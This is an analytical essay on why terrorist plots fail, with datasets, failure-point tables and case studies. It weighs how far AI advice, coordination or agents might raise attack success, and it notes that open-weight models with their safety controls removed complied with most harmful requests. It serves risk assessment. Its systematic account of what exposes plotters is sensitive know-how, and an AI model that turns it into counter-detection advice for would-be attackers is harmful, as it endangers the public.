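# AI assistance and the mistakes that stop clandestine plots

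## How plots fail and what AI help could mean

A clandestine plot is a plan for an attack or a crime that the plotters try to keep secret until they act. Most known terrorist plots in Western countries never reached their goal, because police arrested the plotters, the equipment did not work, or somebody lost interest. *Jihadist Terrorist Plots in the United States* (2017), by START, a terrorism research consortium based at the University of Maryland, covers 121 jihadist plots. Outsiders such as police, relatives and bystanders wholly or partly stopped 82 per cent of them. *Plots, attacks, and the measurement of terrorism* (Hegghammer and Ketchley, 2023) uses the term "plot attrition" for the tendency of plots to fail between first intention and attack.

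Some plots fail because of plain mistakes. Petter Nesser of the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment has kept a chronology of jihadist plots in Europe since the early 2000s, and in a keynote published by the University of Oslo he called some of the plotters' errors very amateurish. In ordinary life, AI chatbots help people avoid mistakes by checking plans, answering follow-up questions and catching what a beginner would miss. If mistakes stop most plots, a tool that prevents them could allow more plots to succeed.

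AI help could greatly increase the number of successful attacks, because few plots succeed now. Suppose plotters in some country start 100 plots a year and 15 succeed. If AI help made one in five of the other 85 succeed, it would add 17 attacks and more than double the total.

But a plot can have several things wrong with it, and fixing one lets it succeed only if nothing else would have stopped it. Suppose instead that 80 of the 100 plots contain police informants, and that half of all plots, with or without an informant, rely on equipment that will not work. The ten plots with neither problem succeed. Perfect technical advice would fix the equipment in 50 plots but produce only ten more attacks, because informants would still stop the other 40. The effect of AI help therefore depends on which failures it can remove and how often each is the only one stopping a plot.

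### Failed and foiled plots

An unsuccessful plot is any plan for an attack or crime that did not achieve what the plotters intended. START's researchers divide these plots into failed and foiled ones. A plot failed if the cause was internal, meaning that the plotters made a mechanical mistake or changed their minds. It was foiled if a member of the public, a friend, a relative or the authorities intervened.

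START uses two further labels, "completed" and "successful". A plot is completed if the plotters carried their actions through to the final stage, even if nothing happened as a result. It is successful if the planned violent act took place, whatever the death toll or political consequences. This definition of success is deliberately narrow. Crenshaw and LaFree's *Countering Terrorism* (2017) points out that success and failure in terrorism are often hard to tell apart, since an attack that kills nobody may still frighten a city.

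The four labels are independent, so more than one can apply to the same plot. For example, a man leaves a bomb at a station, but it does not go off. He then draws a knife, but two commuters pin him to the floor before he can use it. His plot is labelled both "failed", for the bombing, and "foiled", for the stabbing.

Nesser uses "foiled" differently from START, counting any plot that breaks down before the attack, including when the plotter blundered or changed their mind. Many of Nesser's foiled plots would therefore be failed plots in START's data, so the two sets of figures can't be compared directly.

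START's terms can also mislead because they record what ended a plot, not whose mistake made that possible. If a man boasts of his plan to an undercover officer, his plot counts as foiled even though he blundered badly. Dahl (2011), in *The Plots that Failed*, studied 176 unsuccessful plots against American targets over 25 years and concluded that conventional law enforcement, not imaginative analysis, stopped most of them. This could be because careless plotters make routine police work easy, or because routine police work catches even careful people. AI that prevents carelessness would matter much more in the first case.

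### The five stages of a plot

START divides the life of a plot into five stages:

1. Communication of intent: the plotters tell somebody what they mean to do.
2. Acquiring capability: they try to get hold of weapons, materials or other means.
3. Practice and training.
4. Laying out the plan: they settle on a target and a method.
5. Implementation, which START also calls the "out the door" phase.

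The order varies. Some plotters choose a target long before they try to acquire anything.

For each plot, the researchers record the stage at which somebody discovered it and the stage it had reached when it ended. These can be far apart. In a sting operation, for example, undercover officers may learn of a plot at the first stage, supply weapons that do not work, and wait until the suspect tries to use them. The plot is then recorded as reaching implementation, but that does not show that the suspect could have got that far alone. START also has a category for plots discovered only "after the fact", for instance when police arrest someone for another reason and then learn what else he was planning.

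The scheme starts when a plot is discussed rather than when someone first thinks of it, so a plot enters the record when other people could have known about it. The middle stages give others more chances to notice the plot because they involve precursor acts, which are visible preparatory steps such as buying, travelling or meeting. Operational security is the set of habits a group uses to try to keep its plans secret, and much of it consists of managing the moments when others could notice these acts.

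### Where plots break down

A failure point is a step or condition at which plots are known to fail or be discovered. Seven failure points cover most cases in the literature.

| Failure point | How it ends a plot | Usual label |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure to other people | A plotter tells a friend, relative or online contact, who alerts the authorities | Foiled |
| Informants | Someone in the plotter's circle, or an officer posing as a helper, works for the police | Foiled |
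| Surveillance | The authorities are already watching the plotter's messages, movements or associates | Foiled |
| Chance encounters with police | A traffic stop or an unrelated arrest exposes the plan | Foiled |
| Technical failure | A weapon or other equipment does not work | Failed |
| Poor logistics or coordination | People, money or materials are not where the plan needs them | Failed |
| Loss of will | A plotter has second thoughts, or the group drifts apart | Failed |

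Researchers on targeted violence call the first of these leakage: a plotter's disclosure of intent to other people before acting.

In practice, a failure in one row can lead to a failure in another. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang, 2026) describes one such case. Grégoire Moutaux, a French far-right extremist, planned attacks around the Euro 2016 football championship and offered a Ukrainian serviceman money for weapons. The serviceman told Ukraine's security service, which let the sale go ahead under its own control and arrested Moutaux at the Polish border. His supply problem had led to a disclosure, which produced an informant. A chatbot could have given Moutaux plenty of advice, but he would still have had to approach somebody with weapons to sell.

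### Advice, coordination and automation

"AI help" can mean several things, and they bear on different rows of the table. Kempkey and colleagues write about catastrophic terrorism, but their way of dividing the problem works for smaller plots too. They treat expected harm as a product:

expected harm = attempt rate × success rate × severity

AI could raise the number of successful attacks by increasing either the number of attempts or the success rate, and the two need not rise together. If chatbots encourage people who would otherwise never have started, attempts go up, but the success rate may well fall because the newcomers are less able.

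Advice is the simplest kind of help. The plotter gets answers from a model but still carries out every step. Kempkey and colleagues argue that this differs from older sources of information. A manual cannot answer a follow-up question or work out what has gone wrong. A human mentor can, but every conversation with a mentor might reach an informant or an eavesdropper. A chatbot offers some of the mentor's flexibility to a person working alone. If that is right, advice affects both the risk of technical failure and the risk of disclosure.

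The main reason for doubt, given in the same paper, is that bomb-making manuals have been freely available for decades without producing a surge in sophisticated attacks, because plotters still had to obtain materials, build a working device and get it to a target unnoticed. Kempkey and colleagues rate a near-term rise in attempts, and in the success rate, as no more than "a realistic possibility".

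Coordination means helping several people or groups work together by passing messages, keeping track of who does what and finding partners. They are most uncertain about this kind of help. Iran took four decades to build its network of allied armed groups through training, money and personal ties, and AI might shorten such a process by taking over routine communication and logistics. Yet they know of no case in which AI enabled groups to collaborate when they previously could not, and they judge any near-term effect unlikely. Distrust, ideology and rivalry keep groups apart, and better scheduling does not remove those obstacles. Many plots involve only one person, so help with coordination does not apply to them.

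Automation goes furthest, because the AI does some of the work. An agent is an AI system that carries out a series of actions towards a goal with little human direction. In principle, an agent could replace an accomplice, leaving one fewer person who might talk. How much an agent can do depends heavily on the kind of plot. In hacking, agents can already find weaknesses in software and carry out intrusions with minimal human involvement. For physical attacks, Kempkey and colleagues describe the final step of deployment as the least developed of agents' abilities. They expect capable agents to make higher attempt and success rates likely in future, but warn that their ratings express confidence that a rate will rise and don't estimate by how much.

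Agents might also save plotters time. Kaplan (2012) notes in *Estimating the Duration of Jihadi Terror Plots in the United States* that the longer plots last, the more of them are under way at any moment. A longer plot also gives the police more time to discover it, since a friend may worry or an informant may report it. Kempkey and colleagues suggest that agents could cut some work from weeks to hours, but most of that saving would be in computer work. Deliveries, journeys and meetings, which other people see, would still take as long as before.

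Other analysts expect modest change. Subrahmanian (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, thinks AI is more likely to lower barriers, including barriers to planning, than to transform terrorism overnight. Broekaert and Clarke, in *The Pandemonium Narrative and Its Limits*, similarly conclude that AI makes the likelier Islamic State scenarios, such as help with operational planning, only moderately more severe. They add that small gains in efficiency can compound. The overall effect could therefore be larger than a single plot would suggest.

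### Hosted and open-weight models

Whether a conversation with an AI is private depends on where the model runs. A hosted model runs on its provider's computers, and the user reaches it through a website or an app. The provider can log what users type, review it, refuse requests and close accounts. It can also make a provider report, which is a referral to the police about a user's conversations. A plotter who confides in a hosted model instead of a human mentor is therefore in effect confiding in a company, which could become a witness.

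Anybody can download the weights of an open-weight model, which are the numbers it learned in training and that determine its answers. People can then alter the model and run it on their own machines without the developer seeing what they do with it. The campaign group Tech Against Terrorism tested 27 leading models in 2026, and open models stripped of their safety controls complied with almost every request, according to a notice from the Deutscher Präventionstag (2026), a German crime-prevention congress.

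The division is not absolute, because companies also offer open-weight models as an online service and can then keep logs. Neither kind of model removes the risk that a shop assistant or flatmate will report the plot, or that a supposed accomplice works for the police.

### Missing plots and missing comparisons

The first of two problems with all the evidence on this subject is that researchers cannot count plots that nobody discovered. Kaplan drew his plots from terrorism-related indictments and successful attacks. A person who planned an attack, told no one and gave up would appear in neither. Nesser includes unexecuted plots only if there is sound evidence of intent, a target and material preparation, though a clear official statement that an attack was in the making can replace evidence of a target. These criteria are a sensible guard against official exaggeration, but they exclude vague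 and early plots, which are probably the ones that people abandon most often. Hegghammer and Ketchley consider plot data more complete than data on attacks alone, but still limited.

Studying only the plots that come to light can mislead researchers about why plots fail. In an invented example, ten people in a country each plan an attack. Four confide in somebody and the police arrest them, two carry out their attacks, and four tell no one and drop the idea. A researcher who finds only the first six plots concludes that disclosure ended every unsuccessful one. It actually ended half of them, and loss of will ended the other half.

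The evidence on AI use has a similar problem. Known cases are mostly those in which investigators recovered the conversations or a provider reported them. They leave out plotters who used a private model and were never noticed, which makes AI look less useful to plotters than it is. They also leave out plotters who gave up after a chatbot refused to help, which makes AI look more useful than it is.

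The other problem is working out what would have happened without the AI. Uplift is how much better a person does with AI than the same person would have done without it, and the presence of a chatbot in a case file does not measure it. In *"Tell me how to make a bomb"*, an analysis for the International Centre for Counter-Terrorism, Renard, Cook and Vlagyimirova (2026) count at least eleven plots in Europe and North America since the beginning of 2025 that involved generative AI. That figure measures use rather than uplift. Kempkey and colleagues find limited evidence that AI helped plotters in 2025 much more than older methods would have.

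Suppose a man asks a chatbot when a public building opens and which bus goes there, and then attacks the building. Prosecutors read out the conversation, and newspapers report an AI-assisted attack. But the chatbot gave him almost no uplift, because he could have found the same information with a search engine in a minute. If it had given him the wrong opening hours, he might have found the building closed, and the uplift would have been negative. Researchers can measure uplift on a single task by giving some volunteers a chatbot and others only the internet, but they can't rerun a real plot without the chatbot to see whether it would have turned out differently.

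## What counts of terrorist plots show about failure

Researchers have collected hundreds of terrorist plots and recorded how each one ended. Across these collections, outsiders stopped most of the violent plots that failed, and technical failure alone stopped a small minority. Findings differ on whether plotters succeed more often when they act alone, and even on whether most plots fail.

### Which plots get counted

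Dahl studied only unsuccessful plots, and found 176 of them, dating from 1987 to October 2010, in press reports, government statements and court records. Of these, 103 were mainly domestic and 73 mainly overseas, excluding Iraq and Afghanistan. Dahl counted a plot as unsuccessful if it was never carried out, for whatever reason, or if it killed none of its intended victims and did no significant damage.

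START's collection of 121 jihadist plots against the United States between 1993 and 2017 draws on similar public sources but includes successful plots. Fifteen succeeded completely and another ten succeeded in part.

*Building on Clues* (Strom, Hollywood and colleagues, 2011) covers plots of every ideology against American targets from 1999 to 2009. It draws on terrorism databases, government reports, press coverage and advocacy groups' lists. Of the 86 plots it found, 68 were foiled and 18 were executed. The "executed" plots include attacks in which the weapon malfunctioned, so the attempt to bomb an airliner on Christmas Day 2009 appears among them and also among Dahl's failures.

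*The Mobilization Puzzle* (Jensen, Doody and colleagues, 2023) introduces a much larger dataset, PIRUS-Plots, which contains 1,433 ideologically motivated crimes from 1990 to 2021 by people who radicalised in the United States. It draws on court and police records, news articles, biographies and personal statements. It includes a plot only if somebody took at least one practical step, such as trying to acquire a weapon. The researchers classify 674 of the cases as mass-casualty plots, meaning the aim was to kill or injure four or more people. The rest were 284 smaller violent plots, 243 property crimes and 232 financial crimes.

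The American Terrorism Study, a database run from the University of Arkansas, starts from federal court cases. START's *Temporal Sequencing, Incident Sophistication, and Terrorist Outcomes* (2016) uses it to examine 504 plots between 1980 and 2015. Environmental extremists were behind 126 of them.

| Dataset | Period | Plots in the calculation | Share that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| START | 1993–2017 | 121 jihadist plots | 12% fully, 21% at least partly |
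| Strom and colleagues | 1999–2009 | 86 plots meant to cause casualties or catastrophic damage | 21% reached execution |
| Jensen and colleagues | 1990–2021 | 1,201 violent plots and property crimes | 43% |
| American Terrorism Study | 1980–2015 | 475 plots of all kinds | 60% at least partly |

The rates differ so much largely because the datasets treat attacks on property differently. Strom and colleagues found more than 135 attacks on property by animal rights and environmental groups, none of which had been foiled. They left these attacks out, partly because information about them was scarce and partly because investigators give them lower priority. Including 135 more successes would have raised their success rate from 21 per cent to 69 per cent.

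The same gap appears inside PIRUS-Plots, where 76.5 per cent of property crimes succeeded, against 27.9 per cent of mass-casualty plots. A plot counts as a success if the plotters managed to use their weapon, whatever the result. *What Went Wrong* (2025), a comparison of unsuccessful and completed far-right plots in the journal *Crime & Delinquency*, starts from the premise that terrorist plots fail more often than they succeed. That is true of mass-casualty plots, but most property crimes succeed.

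Counting attacks but not plots leads to larger errors. *Introducing the Jihadi Plots in Europe Dataset (JPED)* (2023) presents almost two decades of records from the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment, where Nesser works. Measuring the jihadist threat to Western Europe by launched attacks alone would miss 58.2 per cent of the activity. It would also misjudge the threat's character, because attacks show a trend towards small operations by individuals, while networks kept planning big ones that the authorities foiled.

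Hegghammer and Ketchley studied European jihadism and found that common statistical designs for research on the causes of terrorism can give different answers depending on whether the researcher counts plots or attacks. Adjusting for the strength of a state's security services did not solve the problem. Anyone looking for the influence of AI in attack figures will face the same problem, because a rise in attacks could mean that more people are plotting or that fewer plots are failing.

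### Who stopped the plots

Of the 176 plots Dahl classifies, outsiders thwarted 128. Plotters attempted 15 attacks that failed in execution, and they called off another nine plots. The sources on the remaining 24 were too sparse or contradictory to establish a cause.

Domestic plots made up 89 of the 128 thwarted plots and are the best documented. Informants, undercover agents or tips from the public helped stop 66 of them. Intercepted phone calls, emails or internet activity helped stop 11. Dahl also lists eight chance encounters with police, seven cases involving overseas intelligence, seven involving interrogations of detainees, six involving other police work, and five in which the plotters announced their plans or made public threats.

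Those numbers add up to 110, not 89, because Dahl allows several causes for one plot. In the Fort Dix case of 2007, for instance, a shop worker's tip led the FBI to place two informants among the plotters. Some of the 66 plots that involved a human source might have come to light without one, so the figure does not show how many would otherwise have gone ahead.

Datasets can also seem to contradict each other because they record different moments in an investigation. START records what mainly foiled each plot. Surveillance comes first at 36 per cent, followed by informants at 29 per cent, while tips from the community and families account for only 17 per cent. Jensen and colleagues record how the police first learned of each plot, and surveillance rarely appears. Community tips revealed about a third of the foiled mass-casualty plots, informants and undercover officers about a quarter, and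 relatives and friends nearly a tenth. If a neighbour's phone call led to three months of surveillance, the plot could be counted under tips by Jensen and colleagues and under surveillance by START.

For the question about AI, the first discovery matters more, because without it there may be no surveillance at all. Strom and colleagues trace the 68 foiled plots in their study back to the initial clue:

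- In 29 cases, it was a report of a specific plot. Twelve of these were tips from the public, and in another twelve the plotter had approached an informant or undercover agent.
- In 17 cases, it was an association with known terrorism.
- In 12 cases, police were investigating another crime.
- In 10 cases, it was a report of suspicious activity.

Only three full investigations began because officials had linked the suspects to other cases or to existing intelligence. The researchers warn that public sources probably understate the contribution of secret intelligence.

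How the authorities discover plots also depends on which threats they look for. IBTimes UK's *Far-right lone wolves 'pose greater threat' than Islamists acting alone* describes research on European lone actors that attributed 88 per cent of foiled religiously inspired plots to intelligence and 40 per cent of foiled right-wing plots to chance. The report suggested that intelligence agencies were better tuned to religious extremists. If so, a table of why plots failed partly reflects which threats the authorities were watching for at the time.

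Many plots end early, according to START's figures on the stages of plots. Of 114 plots with enough information, outsiders discovered 61 when the plotters communicated their intent. Thirteen of the 61 went no further, and another 21 ended while the plotters were still trying to acquire weapons or other means. In those 34 plots, nearly a third of the 114, technical ability had barely mattered, and better instructions would have been little help to plotters who had no materials and whose plans the police already knew about.

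### What sting operations do to the numbers

Another 12 of the 61 plots that outsiders discovered at the first stage still reached implementation. Most were stings with inert weapons. These 12 make up more than a quarter of the 42 plots that START's table lists as reaching implementation.

Stings also affect the count of technical failures. Dahl counts a plot in which the police supplied a fake weapon as thwarted rather than as a failed attempt. This is sensible, because the plotter's own equipment did not fail. But because of the sting, nobody found out whether he could have produced anything that worked.

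Some of these plots might not have existed without the stings. Critics say stings can amount to entrapment, in which the state induces someone to commit a crime he would not otherwise have committed. Defence lawyers often make this argument and point to the informants' own records. In the Fort Dix case, one of the two informants was reportedly a convicted felon. Critics also say the police unfairly target ethnic and religious minorities with stings.

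Jensen and colleagues find some support for the complaint about unfair targeting. Informants and undercover agents helped foil 316 plots in their data. Jihadists were behind 41.8 per cent of these, and anti-government or white supremacist plotters were behind less than a quarter.

The main reason to let a plot run is to gather evidence. Dahl describes how American authorities tended to move quickly in the first years after the September 11, 2001 attacks, and sometimes ended up with weak prosecutions of people whose plots had not got very far. Waiting until suspects try to acquire weapons gives prosecutors stronger evidence to take to court.

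The two sides disagree about what the suspect would have done if the informant had never appeared. He might have found a real supplier, or he might have kept talking and eventually lost interest. A conviction does not show which he would have done. Strom and colleagues leave out acquittals, which removes some of the weakest cases but does not resolve the question.

Why plots seem to fail could depend on whether the targets of stings would have given up on their own. If 20 of Dahl's 128 thwarted plots were stings against people who would otherwise have drifted away, then without the stings the number thwarted would fall to 108, and the number that ended through loss of will would rise from nine to 29. The police would then seem to have prevented fewer attacks, and motivation would seem to matter more. The forecast for AI would also change, since a chatbot that kept such a person interested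 might do more damage than one that corrected his technical errors.

### Comparing failures with successes

A list of failed plots cannot show what causes failure, because the same features may be just as common in successful plots. If three quarters of failed plots contained an informant, but so did three quarters of successful ones, informants would be making no visible difference. Dahl acknowledges this limitation and notes that informants or undercover agents may well have been involved in investigating groups that went on to attack.

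Warnings are not always enough to stop a plot. Strom and colleagues found clues that could have exposed seven of the 18 executed plots in their study. In four of the seven, the authorities did not fully pursue the clue or did not pass it on. In the other three, the attacker was already under investigation or court supervision, or had made airport officials suspicious.

The American Terrorism Study allows a proper comparison because it contains plenty of both outcomes. Plots with more known preparatory acts succeeded less often:

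| Known preparatory acts | Plots | At least partly successful |
|---|---|---|
| 0–2 | 147 | 68% |
| 3–5 | 64 | 61% |
| 6–10 | 50 | 54% |
| More than 10 | 81 | 23% |

START takes this to mean that complicated plots give the police more to notice. That is plausible, but the causation could also run the other way. The data, mostly from indictments, cover only acts that investigators learned about. An informant who spends a year inside a group will record many meetings and purchases that investigators would otherwise have missed. Some plots may therefore have long lists of acts because the police were already working to stop them.

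Planning time is less consistently related to success. When the first known preparation came within three weeks of the planned date, 83 per cent of plots succeeded at least in part. The rate fell to 66 per cent for plots of 22 to 90 days and 37.5 per cent for those of 91 to 120 days, then rose to 60 per cent for longer ones. The 91-to-120-day group contained only 16 plots, and the researchers could measure planning time for only 262 of the 504 plots. The figures do not show that each extra week of planning makes failure more likely.

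The datasets differ most clearly on how success varies with the number of participants. In the American Terrorism Study, 50 per cent of plots with one participant succeeded at least partly, compared with 61 per cent of those with two or three and 73 per cent of those with four or more. Strom and colleagues found that lone individuals carried out nearly 30 per cent of their plots, small groups 11 per cent and large groups 20 per cent. Loners also did better in START's jihadist data, where 63.2 per cent of the lone wolves and possible lone wolves had some success.

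The last figure, 63.2 per cent, covers only "lone wolves", which START defines as people with no direct outside guidance and no face-to-face contact with fellow conspirators or supposed sympathisers. Only 14 per cent of the plots fitted that definition, although two thirds involved a single attacker. The figure matches 12 successes out of 19, so a few different outcomes would change it considerably.

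The mixture of ideologies probably explains part of the disagreement. A quarter of the plots in the American Terrorism Study were environmental, and Strom and colleagues' search suggests that the police rarely foil such attacks. If environmental extremists also tended to work in groups, groups would look successful even if working together gave them no advantage. *Opportunity, Group Structure, Temporal Patterns, and Successful Outcomes of Far-Right Terrorism Incidents* (Klein, Gruenewald and Smith, 2016) used the same database but covered only the far right. In that sample, success was associated with acting alone, using conventional weapons and committing relatively few precursor acts.

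Jensen and colleagues tried to separate such influences with logistic regression, a method that estimates how each factor changes the odds of success when the others stay the same. Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so a plot with an even chance has odds of 1. In their model of violent plots:

- an informant cut the odds of success by 93 per cent, which would take an even chance down to about 7 per cent
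- a tip from a bystander cut them by 92 per cent
- trying to recruit others cut them by 82 per cent
- expressing a threat beforehand cut them by 79 per cent
- choosing a bombing or an assassination, which the researchers class as difficult plots, cut them by 82 per cent.

Acting alone made no statistically significant difference, and neither did military experience or training for the plot. If lack of skill were the main obstacle, trained people would probably do noticeably better. The evidence is only suggestive, because a record of training does not show how competent someone became, and training may itself attract attention.

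Some of the large effects are also less informative than they look. Acquiring a weapon raised the odds of success about tenfold, but the researchers define success as using a weapon, so the link is close to true by definition. A bystander's tip may be easier to find in court records when it led to an arrest than when the police ignored it. The model also uses 1,516 records for 958 violent plots, apparently because each participant has a separate record, which gives large groups extra weight.

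Even so, the factors associated with failure mostly involve other people, such as an informant, a bystander who reports the plot, or a possible recruit who refuses and tells someone. Comparisons like this one and *What Went Wrong* are a better guide to what AI might change than lists of foiled plots, because they can show whether a supposed cause of failure is rarer among successful plots.

### The most that technical advice could change

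Dahl's figures give a rough ceiling for the share of failures that better technical advice could have prevented. The clearest candidates are the 15 attacks that failed in execution, 8.5 per cent of the 176. If all 24 plots with no known cause of failure also had technical problems, the share would be 22 per cent. If the nine plotters or groups who called off their plans did so only because the work was too difficult, it would reach 27 per cent. Outsiders stopped the remaining 73 per cent of the plots.

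The upper limit is lower for domestic plots. Subtracting the thwarted and unexplained cases from the 103 leaves only six that failed in execution or that the plotters called off. Those six are 6 per cent of the 103, and adding all the unexplained cases raises the share to 14 per cent.

START's labels overlap, but the totals can be separated. Of the 121 plots, 96 had no success at all. Six of those 96 failed purely for internal reasons, and in another seven both the plotters' own failings and an outside intervention played a part. EU countries reported 58 attacks for 2024, of which 34 were completed, 19 were foiled and five failed, according to Europol figures given by the Irish news site Gript.

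| Dataset | Failed plots as a share of unsuccessful ones |
|---|---|
| Dahl, 1987–2010 | 9%, or 22% if every unexplained case was technical |
| START, 1993–2017 | 6%, or 14% including plots that were also foiled |
| Jensen and colleagues, 1990–2000 | 11% |
| Jensen and colleagues, 2001–2010 | 28% |
| Jensen and colleagues, 2011–2021 | 9% |
| EU countries, 2024 | 21% |

These shares are not strictly comparable. START and Jensen and colleagues count changes of mind as failures, so their figures overstate technical trouble. Within PIRUS-Plots, though, failed plots fell from more than a quarter of unsuccessful plots in the 2000s to less than a tenth in the following decade. During the same period, American extremists increasingly turned to simple attacks, in which less can go wrong. Technical advice therefore had less to fix by 2021 than it would have had in 2005.

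The true effect could be smaller than the ceiling, since a plot with working equipment can still fail for another reason. A chatbot could also lower plotters' success rate by giving them the confidence to attempt the difficult kinds of attack.

Dahl's 8.5 per cent also seems too low, even for technical problems, because some technical accidents bring in the police, and those plots then count as thwarted. In 1995, for example, a fire in a Manila flat exposed a plan to bomb a dozen airliners. Other plotters get caught because they seek help. The 12 who approached an informant or undercover agent in Strom and colleagues' study account for 18 per cent of the foiled plots. A chatbot could have replaced some of those approaches, but not those made to get weapons or recruits.

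The ceiling also leaves out attacks that went ahead but did less harm than the attackers wanted. In PIRUS-Plots, the plotters used a weapon in 27.9 per cent of mass-casualty plots, but only 9.1 per cent killed or injured at least four people. AI help could make attacks more severe without reducing the number of unsuccessful plots.

Failures that make up a small share of plots can still be numerous compared with the successes. Among mass-casualty plots in PIRUS-Plots, 8.3 per cent failed through the plotters' own errors or decisions. If perfect advice had turned all of these into attacks, the share of plots in which plotters used a weapon would have risen from 27.9 to 36.2 per cent, or 30 per cent more attacks. In START's data, turning the six purely internal failures into successes would have raised the number of plots with some success from 25 to 31, an increase of 24 per cent. Both calculations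 assume that the number of attempts stays the same, and both use only plots from before chatbots came into wide use.

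## Case studies of how plotters gave themselves away

Counts show that informants and tips stopped far more plots than faulty equipment did, but not why plotters let an informant in or gave a neighbour something to report. Individual cases can show this, and four kinds of cause recur in them: ignorance of something another person could have told the plotters; character, which covers vanity, impatience and carelessness; relationships with the people plotters trust, need or live among; and chance. Better advice should help most with ignorance, so it matters how many plots ignorance ruined.

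### The Fort Dix videotape

In January 2006 a group of men in New Jersey asked a branch of Circuit City, an electronics chain, to copy a videotape onto DVD. The tape showed them chanting and firing what the shop assistant took to be automatic rifles. He went home unsure whether it was serious and told his family. The next day he spoke to his managers and rang the police. Local officers sent a copy to state officials, and it then went to the FBI.

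Dahl describes the FBI's investigation over the following 15 months. The FBI hired an informant, Mahmoud Omar, who started by visiting a grocery shop owned by one man's family. Omar passed himself off as an Egyptian with a military background and recorded more than 100 hours of conversation. The FBI later placed a second informant in the group to check on him. The men looked over several military sites and preferred Fort Dix, an army base where one of them had delivered pizzas for his family's restaurant. In May 2007 two of them went to Omar's flat to buy automatic rifles, and the police arrested the group. A jury convicted five men of conspiring to kill military personnel. Four received life sentences and the other received 33 years. A sixth man pleaded guilty to a lesser charge and received 20 months.

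Handing that tape to a stranger was careless and perhaps a little ignorant. The men also gave themselves away by trusting Omar for more than a year. They needed him, or somebody like him, because they did not have the rifles they wanted.

The second error depended on the first. The FBI sent Omar only because the shop assistant had rung the police, so if the men had never gone to the shop, there might have been no informant. Dahl counts this as one of 66 domestic plots in which a human source played a part, a classification that doesn't show that better technique might have saved it. A tool that prevented slips like the visit to the shop could therefore do more for plotters than the totals suggest, though these men would still have had to find someone to sell them rifles.

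The informants may also have kept the plot going. One had reportedly expressed hatred for the United States, and the other bragged about wanting to kill and not being afraid to die. It is hard to know how much of the men's determination came from the informants.

### The fire in Manila

Operation Bojinka was a plan to destroy 11 or 12 American airliners over the Pacific within hours of each other. The group behind it had relevant knowledge and experience. Its organiser, Ramzi Yousef, had studied electrical engineering in Britain and planned the 1993 World Trade Center bombing, and his childhood friend Abdul Hakim Murad was a qualified commercial pilot. They had tested the method in December 1994, when a small bomb on a Philippine airliner killed a passenger.

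In January 1995 a fire broke out while the two men were mixing chemicals in their Manila flat. Both fled, but Yousef then insisted that Murad go back for a laptop. The police thought this suspicious and detained Murad. Investigators opened the laptop's encrypted files and found flight schedules, an outline of the attack, and plans to kill Pope John Paul II and to crash an aircraft into CIA headquarters. Yousef got away and was caught later.

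The account comes from the Homeland Security Institute's *Underlying Reasons for Success and Failure of Terrorist Attacks* (2007), a set of case studies written for the US Department of Homeland Security. The report attributes the failure directly to poor operational security, citing Murad's return to the flat, the amount of detail on the laptop, and the men's odd behaviour towards the building's staff from the day they moved in.

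Chance probably played a larger part than that. The police do not seem to have been investigating the men before the fire, and nobody had reported their odd behaviour. Even skilled people sometimes have accidents with dangerous materials. The hurried decision to send someone back turned the accident into a disaster for the plot. Yousef presumably knew the risk, since he sent Murad instead of going himself, so an adviser, human or artificial, could only have told him what he already knew.

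The outcome also depended on the police, who could have dismissed the fire as a domestic accident. The institute's analysts credit the Philippine security services with turning a minor incident into an international investigation.

### Eight plots side by side

Bojinka is one of eight plots in the Homeland Security Institute study, four against passenger trains and four against aircraft. For each one, the analysts set out the steps from planning to attack and examined factors such as training, secrecy, technical trouble and what the police knew. They judged the plotters' success by the immediate damage, the disruption over weeks or months, and any lasting effect on policy or public life.

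Judging from the institute's accounts, these were the main causes of trouble in each case:

| Plot | Outcome | What did most of the damage |
|---|---|---|
| Air France hijacking, 1994 | Commandos killed the hijackers at Marseille | Ignorance of the aircraft, and careless talk |
| Bojinka, 1994–95 | Police found the plans after a fire | Chance, then haste |
| Tokyo subway, 1995 | The attack went ahead, but the weapon worked only partly | Lack of practical skill |
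| New York subway, 1997 | Police arrested the plotters, probably a day before the attack | A boast to an outsider |
| September 11, 2001 | Succeeded with three of four aircraft | On the fourth, passengers who had learned of the others |
| London, 7 July 2005 | Succeeded | None that stopped it |
| London, 21 July 2005 | The bombs failed | Lack of practical skill |
| Transatlantic airliners, 2006 | Police arrested the plotters before they were ready | Neighbours who noticed them |

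The New York case is the clearest example of a plot that no technical adviser could have saved. The plotters had assembled working weapons, chosen a target that was easy to reach and studied it in advance. Then one of them told an outsider about the plan and showed him the weapons. The man told railway police, who told the New York Police Department. If he or the officers had taken it for bragging, the attack would most likely have happened the next day.

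The plotters in the 2006 airliner case drew attention without having to tell anyone their plans. According to the institute's study, which came out before the trial, Muslim residents of Walthamstow in east London told the police about a group of angry young men in the area shortly after the July 2005 bombings. By December several of the men were under surveillance, and when one of them paid cash for a flat in June 2006, MI5, the domestic intelligence service, put recording equipment in it. Two of the men recorded martyrdom videos there on 9 August. The police moved in the next morning, after the arrest of an associate in Pakistan raised fears that the rest would scatter. The plotters had not yet bought airline tickets, and at least two had no passport.

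The analysts think that good operational security in the later stages would not have helped these men, because they were already under surveillance. Their anger had given them away months before they had much of a plan to hide. It was also unclear whether their technical preparations would have worked, and a US official doubted that the explosives would have brought down an aircraft. If the official was right, the plot had at least two flaws, and only the first became apparent.

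The Air France hijackers made both kinds of mistake. They knew too little about the aircraft they had seized, which led to the stop in Marseille where French commandos stormed it. Information could have prevented that mistake. But they also discussed the final part of their plan within earshot of hostages whom they then released.

The institute concludes that plots usually succeed or fail before the attack begins, and that carelessness matters only if somebody notices and reports it. Its analysts chose the eight cases because they were instructive, so the cases cannot show how common any pattern is. Some of the plots succeeded, and these had warning signs too. MI5 had come across two of the 7 July bombers through their contact with people in another plot, and a man named Martin Gilbertson says he had reported the group to the authorities, but nothing came of either.

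Bob Ross, who introduced himself as the study's sponsor, did not think better information would have made these plotters more dangerous. The security writer Bruce Schneier had praised the study's findings in a 2008 blog post, *Why Some Terrorist Attacks Succeed and Others Fail*, and a reader joked that the government had listed everything terrorists needed to improve. Ross replied that they "pretty much already know what they need to know" from the internet and training manuals. Another reader objected that asking the public to watch for plots would overwhelm the police with worthless tips, and that the study did not account for this problem. The objection is fair, because case studies of foiled plots include only the tips that turned out to be right.

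### Knowing how and being able to

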